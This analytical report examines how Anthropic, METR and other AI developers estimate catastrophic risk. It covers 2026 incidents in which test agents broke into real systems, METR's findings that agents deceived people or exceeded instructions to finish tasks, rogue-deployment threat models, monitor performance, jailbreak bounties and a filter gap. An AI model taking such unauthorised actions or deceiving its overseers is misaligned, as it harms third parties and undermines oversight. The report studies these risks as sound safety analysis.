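The list of pathways may also be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick recommended giving a probability to everything not yet thought of, and Anthropic's formula includes a term for other pathways. But Anthropic argues that this term is small largely on the grounds that it has thought hard about the list. Mowshowitz objects that preparing for eight named threats does not show that a developer could handle a ninth. The pathways mostly describe purposeful sabotage, whereas much of the damage an OpenAI agent caused in July was incidental to what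 it was trying to do.

Anthropic itself lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic therefore concedes much of the objection about detection, but none of the four limitations concerns a pathway missing from its analysis.

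Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes his objections in the report without changing its conclusions, which is not entirely fair, because Anthropic did rate the overall risk one step higher than its argument implied. He leans towards rating the overall risk "medium", although he thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely and that Claim 1 is probably true for now. He also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" in any case.

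### The incidents of July and August 2026

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test.

| What happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into several other services | OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. It disclosed the other breaches on 28 July |
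| Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and reported the incidents on 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a test, affecting real people and organisations | The AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported this on 4 August |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system in January | Anthropic found this in August, after its first search had missed it |

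The details about OpenAI come from *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), which cites Reuters for the delay. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Porcaro calls the reported data loss fairly benign, since the agent took answers to a benchmark, but adds that it isn't hard to imagine a more sensitive target.

These incidents are the closest thing to an event record for autonomous harm, and they show how much a rate depends on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) states that the first three came from a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, or roughly one incident per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the institute's test. That rate, about one in five,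 is some 10,000 times as high. The institute tested one model on one challenge, with internet access deliberately switched on. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use or how often an incident would become a catastrophe.

All the Claude incidents took place in cybersecurity tests, with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off. In the four that Anthropic found, the developer had also told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this has a reason to attack that it would not have in normal work. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does not treat the incidents as simple misunderstandings. It blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

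### How the incidents changed the rating

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, ten days after the institute's disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company said the recent incidents led it to raise its rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic held that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's test. Anthropic therefore raised the rating to allow for doubt about the whole argument, not because it had revised the value of any term.

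The incidents do bear on particular terms, however, including the harm from known misalignment. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. In the later incidents, Claude models showed the same tendency, and there were real victims. The known damage was small, so the low rating may still be right, but Anthropic can no longer base it only on behavior in simulations.

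The incidents also weaken the claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour and respond. One went undiscovered for about seven months and another for about three, and the company started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. The August report also disclosed a late discovery that did not involve agents, an eleven-month gap in the company's biological safeguards.

The incidents are weaker evidence against Claim 1. The models had not hidden their actions from the transcripts, and Anthropic found the incidents by searching them. Nobody had looked earlier. That failure is easier to fix than a model's ability to conceal what it does, but it means that the absence of reported incidents before July was very little evidence that none had occurred.

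Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in the transcripts covered, but the first scan would have missed sabotage that doesn't involve the internet, such as withholding effort on safety research.

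### METR's review of the February case

METR had already examined another part of Anthropic's reasoning, the company's February argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In a review published in May 2026, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 people chose it, Anthropic could not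 tell whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected to following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, because those people might feel pressure to lower their estimates, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, since one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

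METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up research dramatically without doing all of it. If agents did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, and people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast.

METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Months of public use are good evidence, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

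METR expected Anthropic to respond to the review by correcting its account of the survey and stating that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements. METR therefore published an updated version of the review without its two complaints on these points. The other criticisms and the overall verdict stayed the same. Anthropic also gave METR further details privately, which METR considered meaningful but not sufficient evidence that the risk was lower.

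The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The same terms applied in October to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). These METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the August report, so they could assess the report's argument but not examine the underlying data.

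### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, also from May 2026, examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used the models.

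According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

On motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions so they could finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. METR based these findings mostly on real incidents, some of which companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

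METR judged that monitoring was likely to work because the models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, although the quality of monitoring varied.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

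METR's estimate, like Anthropic's, gives no probabilities. But a rogue deployment is a specific event that investigators could look for, and it would come well before a catastrophe. METR also studied companies over a period instead of judging one model at its release, which suits a risk that can arise while only staff are using a model. The reassuring part of the conclusion assumes that a company is already investigating. The incidents disclosed two months later show that a company may not be, since Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

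### Capabilities that are harder to measure

All these assessments depend on knowing what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The November update added tasks that would probably take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Keeping the measure up to date requires finding longer tasks and timing people on them as models improve.

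AI ability is harder to measure on work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings depend on the opinions of a few people, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

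OpenAI has found a similar gap. Its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. An evaluator who relied on the checkable tasks would therefore overestimate how useful the models are in practice, at least for now.

Anthropic has the same difficulty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company's best task-based research tests have saturated and it now has less confidence in its "low" rating for automated research. Mowshowitz describes a newer test of whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that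 a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2's lead looks substantial on this test, but it is only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general index of capability, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, not on tests of single tasks. In August the company said this had not happened, but with less confidence than before. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

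METR investigated this with much more access than it had for earlier reviews. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.) The range extends well below 2, so the estimate alone doesn't establish that the pace has doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the project, reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

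Outsiders can't easily decide between these readings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Stealth and strategic judgement are the most important abilities to measure when estimating autonomous harm. METR's assessment of the four companies was reassuring partly because agents were weak at both, and Anthropic's Claim 1 depends on a similar weakness. These abilities are harder to score than coding, so developers may be slow to notice when models improve at them.

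## Counting safeguards, and their failures, in the estimate

The last term in Anthropic's misalignment formula is the share of harm that safeguards leave unmitigated. An estimate of biological misuse needs a similar term:

residual risk = risk without safeguards × share of that risk that gets past the safeguards

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with no safeguards would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack. Safeguards that stopped 90% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded would cut this to 1 in 10,000, and stopping 99% would cut it to 1 in 100,000. A developer that can't tell whether its safeguards stop 90% or 99% is therefore unsure of the remaining risk by a factor of ten, even if its tests of the model are perfect.

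The published figures for this share are judgements. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected a package of measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, and Anterola and colleagues assumed their multipliers for different kinds of release. Anthropic gave no figure in its February 2026 risk report but argued in detail that the share is small.

### How long an attacker would need help

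Anthropic argued that its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them, but its argument for stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, depended on safeguards. The rating depends much more on these safeguards now that Anthropic has concluded that its best model can meaningfully help people make a known weapon.

The February rating of "low" for novel weapons relied on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the relevant uses, partly because doing so could block valuable life sciences research.

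The argument about known weapons starts from Anthropic's expectation that making a biological weapon would take months and that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions along the way. Anthropic therefore worried most about "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past the safeguards on any question in the field. It was less concerned about methods that work only briefly or make the model's answers worse.

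Anthropic said it had no confident view on whether a single session could give an attacker significant help, and that it would trust its safeguards less if it could. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems. The Active Site trial gives this view some support. In the DNA assembly task, nearly half of the AI group used the wrong materials in their last attempts, an error that one good answer might have prevented.

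### Filters and paid testing

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. As evidence that they work, Anthropic reported that it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Contractors who search criminal forums had found none either, though Anthropic admitted they might not have got into the right places. Outside testers privately found some jailbreaks. The company had fixed all but the most recent, but more slowly than it had hoped.

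The one number in the argument is Anthropic's earlier prediction that effective public jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10–20% of the time. This is a forecast of how often the filters would have a known weakness, not of the share of determined attackers they would stop. An attacker who needed help every day would lose most of it, while one who needed help only occasionally might lose very little.

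Anthropic could possibly have measured how often the filters fail through offline monitoring, which uses slower, more accurate classifiers to examine conversations afterwards. In 2025 the company suggested that this method could identify jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people discover them. By February it had given the method lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough. That may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it left the estimate without a useful source of data.

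Anthropic also offers outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak that defeats the filters. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part, trying to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. This is a serious test, but an estimator would also need to know how many hours of work each success takes and how the participants compare with real attackers. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement and use accounts that Anthropic can monitor, so anyone who intends to sell a jailbreak to criminals has good reason to stay away. Anthropic accepts that the programme would be less effective if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

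Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other search methods. If so, a month in which the paid testers find no new jailbreaks is only weak evidence that none existed.

### Exempt users and stolen models

Some customers need answers that the filters would block, so Anthropic exempts them after a manual check. In February, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. A government version of Claude runs without the filters on classified networks, for people with security clearances.

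Anthropic described its procedures as evidence that this is safe. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who need them, instead of to everyone. It also monitors how trusted customers use the models and looks for leaked access keys. This evidence does not include how often a dangerous person still gets access by passing the checks or stealing someone else's key. If this happened to one exemption in 10,000 each year, the life sciences company alone could account for one case a year. Anthropic considered such misuse unlikely "though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

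The fourth safeguard protects the model's weights. Anyone who stole them could run the model without filters, so theft would defeat the other safeguards too. Anthropic believed that most attackers would find theft very difficult, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. It described its security controls but did not give a yearly probability of theft, an estimate that would have to include those groups. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic was still using the same level of protection in August, when it had more capable models to protect.

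Anthropic listed eight ways an attacker might get sustained help, one of which it redacted. It judged using a public jailbreak to be the most likely. But an attacker needs only one of the eight to work, and if each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 15%. Anthropic rated the overall risk for known weapons "very low but not negligible", in both marginal and absolute terms.

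### Eleven months without filters

When Anthropic published that rating, its filters did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers, a gap that The Next Web reports lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, five times as many as the largest exemption in the February report covered. They generated around 133 million exchanges, mostly through accounts that allowed open-ended conversation. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic said many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

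The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the filters and also the logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | – |
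| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly good evidence about the 62 transcripts that nobody could explain as testing, but weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 19 of those 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in these transcripts, because the contractors' job was to ask dangerous questions. The whole review also depends on how often Claude Sonnet 5 overlooked a harmful conversation.

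Anthropic said the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations are reassuring only if an attacker needs sustained help, which was also the starting assumption of the February argument.

In August Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "low" and said that its February rating should also have been "low" instead of "very low". The February models had not changed, but the company had learned that its safeguards covered less than it thought. It had also closed that gap by August, so the actual risk from this source had probably fallen while the published rating rose.

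### Why one gap lowers confidence in other safeguards

The filters had not failed, since nobody had to defeat them. Paid testers work on accounts where the filters are running, so even perfect test results would not have revealed this gap. A developer has to know both how often the filters work and where they are switched on. Mowshowitz writes that there would be a good chance that someone who claimed to have got around the classifiers had avoided them altogether.

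According to its February report, Anthropic checked the coverage of its safeguards by regularly sending the same test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's cloud services, to confirm that all three blocked the same content. This check could find faults only on those three platforms. Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Those platforms were missing from the list of places to protect, so a more careful estimate for each of the eight listed routes would not have corrected the error.

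The gap also shows that safeguards can fail together, since one setting disabled both the filters and the logging. A developer might count these as two layers of defence and multiply their failure rates, but the very small number that results would understate the chance of both failing.

The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's internal checks are good, and that any one system has a 5% chance of a hidden gap if the checks are good and a 50% chance if they are poor. Before any discovery, the chance of a gap in a given system is 14%. Once one system proves to have a gap, the chance that the checks are good drops to about 29%, and the chance of a gap in another system rises to 37%,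 even though the outsider has learned nothing directly about that system.

Other failures in the August report support the same conclusion. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which suggests that it was much better at responding to the problem than at detecting it. Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, and that this went unnoticed for several generations of models.

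Anthropic has started to treat accidentally weakened safeguards as a wider problem. After the summer's agent incidents, it said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's approaches compare

Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that has published no failures may have had none, not looked for them, or kept them private, so the public record can't show whose safeguards are best.

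A developer can also limit access to the model instead of relying on filters. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic likewise had no plans to release Model 2. While the public has no access to a model, the developer doesn't need to estimate how many attackers the filters would stop. But withholding the model does not protect against theft or misuse by staff, and the developer needs that estimate once it releases the model.

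Google DeepMind could also rely on its framework's point that a release adds little risk when similar public models have few safeguards. This argument doesn't require measuring Google DeepMind's own safeguards, but it only supports a claim about marginal risk, and it would weaken if competitors improved their safeguards. Anthropic's February argument was broader because it also addressed absolute risk.

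### What blocked misuse shows about attempts

Safeguards can also provide evidence about how many people try to misuse a model, one of the weakest inputs in Righetti's estimate. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of the report's seven subjects.

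The first difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes the company as saying it blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes researchers who used the models to develop such weapons, a much stronger claim. Research can be useful for a weapon even if the scientist does not intend to make one. An analyst who counted every blocked project would get a higher figure than one who required evidence of intent.

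Selection is a bigger problem. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The number of published cases is therefore

published cases = attempts × share detected × share of detected cases chosen for publication

Ten published cases could mean 20 attempts if Anthropic detected half of them and published every one it detected, or 10,000 if it detected 1% and published a tenth of those. The report doesn't give either share, so nobody can calculate a rate from the cases. There is also no earlier series to compare them with. The Washington Examiner calls the report the AI industry's first known admission that AI misuse overlaps with the development of biological weapons.

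Detection also varied between models and platforms. Anthropic did not log the affected contractor traffic for about the first four months of the period, so its normal monitoring could not have caught misuse there. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Good safeguards could explain this, but so could the restriction of Mythos to approved users.

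Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. This total can't be used as a count of attempts to make weapons, because it covers breaches of several policies, including the rules on which countries may use Claude.

The biological cases show that people with scientific training have sought help with work that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to block. This is relevant to the disagreement among Righetti's reviewers over whether people with technical degrees are more or less likely than others to attempt an attack. But Anthropic may have published more of the scientists' cases because a scientist's misuse is more notable than a novice's.

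## Why published ratings are mostly words

A developer has to say how much risk remains after safeguards. Anthropic uses a short phrase for each threat model. The table shows the ratings from its first two risk reports. The August ratings come from descriptions by Mowshowitz and Axios.

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
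| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; Anthropic later said this should have been "low" | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Three of Anthropic's four risk ratings are now higher than the ones it first published. The ratings for misalignment and known weapons rose because of the summer's agent incidents and the gap in the biological filters. The rating for automated R&D is now "low", up from "very low" in February. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts only the first two increases and states that automated R&D "stays at" low.

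Anthropic uses "low" in two senses, so the confusion is understandable. In the February table, "low" is one step above "very low", but just below the table the company describes the risks from all four threat models as "low". In the release document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". In August it announced a rise from "very low" to "low".

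### What a rating commits a developer to

The rating "very low but not negligible" rules out zero and presumably anything most people would call high, but it gives no probability, time period or size of harm. In the October 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues had written "very low, but not fully negligible", and outsiders can't tell whether dropping "fully" meant anything. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as higher than for previous models but still "very low", so readers can tell that the estimate rose but not by how much.

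A rating like this is almost impossible to prove wrong. A catastrophe next year would not refute it, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and fifty years without one would not refute it either. A single numerical probability has the same problem, but if a developer published many of them, including some for smaller and more frequent events, others could score them against what happened.

It is also unclear whether the words describe likelihood or expected harm. In February, Anthropic wrote that novel weapons are substantially harder to make than known ones, and that the whole chain of events leading to their use is highly unlikely. Yet it gave novel weapons the higher rating. It may have been allowing for the greater damage they could do, or for gaps in its filters, which did not yet cover all the relevant uses, and the phrase "low risk" is consistent with either explanation.

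The ratings also leave out Anthropic's effect on other developers. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it may speed them up, for example by showing that powerful models are profitable, and that they may have weaker safeguards. It called this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk, but said it is inherently difficult to quantify.

Anthropic's own rules attach few consequences to its risk ratings. Under version 3.0 of its policy, if the company finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is "high", and goes ahead partly because its marginal contribution is small, it must also publish an analysis of its competitors and describe its efforts to warn the public. The policy doesn't require anything extra when a rating moves from "very low" to "low".

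### How differently people read the same words

Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described the problem in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, American intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant a probability of about 65% and assumed that his colleagues agreed. When he asked them, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

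Later research found that defining probability words only partly prevents readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports. Many readers gave probabilities well outside the official ranges, usually closer to 50%, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the range beside the word brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

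Experiments have also found that people tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. A reader might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a larger chance in a sentence about a pandemic than in one about rain.

Professional scales differ too. American intelligence agencies now define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, a range that lies mostly above the climate panel's limit. In its August report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". A chance of 5% or more would be alarming for a fault that could contribute to a global catastrophe, so Anthropic presumably meant a much smaller one. Mowshowitz notes that nobody has a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, and therefore calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

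Vague words can also hide disagreement. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support it. If METR meant 1 in 100,000 and Anthropic meant 1 in 1,000, their estimates differed by a factor of 100 and neither would have noticed.

### How other developers state their conclusions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly state something other than the remaining risk, so their conclusions can't be lined up with Anthropic's.

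OpenAI classifies capabilities as "High" or "Critical" under its *Preparedness Framework*. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The same model could receive both OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "low", because the first describes what the model could do without safeguards and the second describes the risk that remains with them in place.

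Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold. It also sets lower alert thresholds to give itself some warning. The result is close to a yes or no, which is clearer than an adjective but doesn't distinguish a model just below a threshold from one far below it.

Meta's February 2025 framework classified models as "moderate", "high" or "critical" risk, depending on how much they would help someone carry out one of the catastrophes it described. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model and would not release a high-risk one until it had reduced the risk. Unlike most of Anthropic's terms, these have definite consequences. But a model's category depended on whether it gave "significant" uplift, which Meta did not quantify.

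xAI's framework of August 2025 looked the most quantitative. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Outsiders could check these targets, but neither is a probability of harm. An attacker who can rephrase a question many times may eventually get an answer from a model that refuses 95% of requests.

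### The reasons developers give

Anthropic explained in February why it found its biological test results hard to interpret. Its models did well on the tests, but the company could not say how much they would help someone through a dangerous project lasting months. It gave three reasons:

- It does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are.
- Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.
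- Developers have to test safe proxy tasks instead of the dangerous work itself.

OpenAI had similarly said of its GPT-4 trial in 2024 that it was difficult to turn such results into calibrated risk thresholds.

These difficulties, which the trials described earlier confirm, are better reasons to give a wide range than to give none. Righetti faced all three and still published an interval of 0.15% to 13% a year in his AI scenario. Readers can see from that interval how little anyone knows, whereas "low, but with substantial uncertainty" conveys it only loosely.

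For automated R&D, the obstacle was disagreement within the company. According to Mowshowitz, it still had no consensus on a likelihood in August. A company in this position could publish the spread of its staff's estimates, as the expert surveys do.

Anthropic also stopped relying on evaluations chosen in advance in October 2024, according to its policy's change log, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. The policy now requires an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. An argument can include more kinds of evidence than a test score can, but this requirement is also harder to fail.

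### The estimates behind the words

Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages instead of reasoning informally. The February report mentions these estimates only in a footnote, without the figures.

The report gives many numbers for things other than the risk itself. In a pilot evaluation, the AI monitor that checks Anthropic's coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, and all five of the real transcripts that researchers had edited to include sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a test of AI research skills. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6. The company still rated the risk from automated R&D "very low", relying mainly on its staff survey. Anthropic can therefore measure parts of the problem, but it uses judgement to get from those measurements to a risk rating.

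By August it had put numbers on one threat, novel weapons. The August report, as Mowshowitz describes it, gives a range for each step towards an attack:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A given group attempts to design such a weapon | 1–10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Somebody then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident | 5–20% per decade |
| Whole chain | From 1 in 20,000 up to 1 in 50 per decade |

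Mowshowitz asks how many groups the estimate assumes. The answer appears to be ten. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Multiplying these results by ten gives 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, the two ends of the published range.

That range spans a factor of 400, and its top, a chance of 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expected a novel weapon to be able to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. By the same reasoning, the expected damage at the top of the range would be at least twice that in Anthropic's example. These figures seem to describe the threat as a whole, and Claude may account for only a small part of it. Even so, few readers would guess from the word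 "low" that the threat could be this large.

### The case for numbers

Publishing figures for the steps let other people dispute them. Mowshowitz objects that 1–10% is too low for the first step, since Anthropic cites evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. Anthropic might reply that an existing programme may not be trying to make something worse than any known disease. He also thinks the figure for release is far too low, given the history of accidents. Nobody could have objected so precisely to the February wording, which called each step "plausible".

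The same is true of other models in this field. Readers can see Righetti's two different rates for assassination plots, and the conflict between 8.4% and 60% in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, only because both works print their figures. Reports that rate risks in words may contain equally large inconsistencies that nobody can find.

Numbers would also make corrections more informative. When Anthropic changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", it didn't say whether it had been wrong by a factor of two or a hundred.

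Numbers also matter for weighing risks against benefits. Anthropic concluded in both reports that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. In February, it supported this conclusion with its ratings and a list of beneficial activities, such as safety research and discounts for non-profit organisations. A reader who accepted every rating and every listed benefit still couldn't tell whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

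Some outside groups have asked for more. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which grades AI companies on safety, calls for quantitative thresholds.

### What happened with nuclear power

The best-known precedent is the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, used event trees, along with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. They estimated that a given reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years. The study's summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

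Critics attacked the figures, and the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall figure for accident risk reliable.

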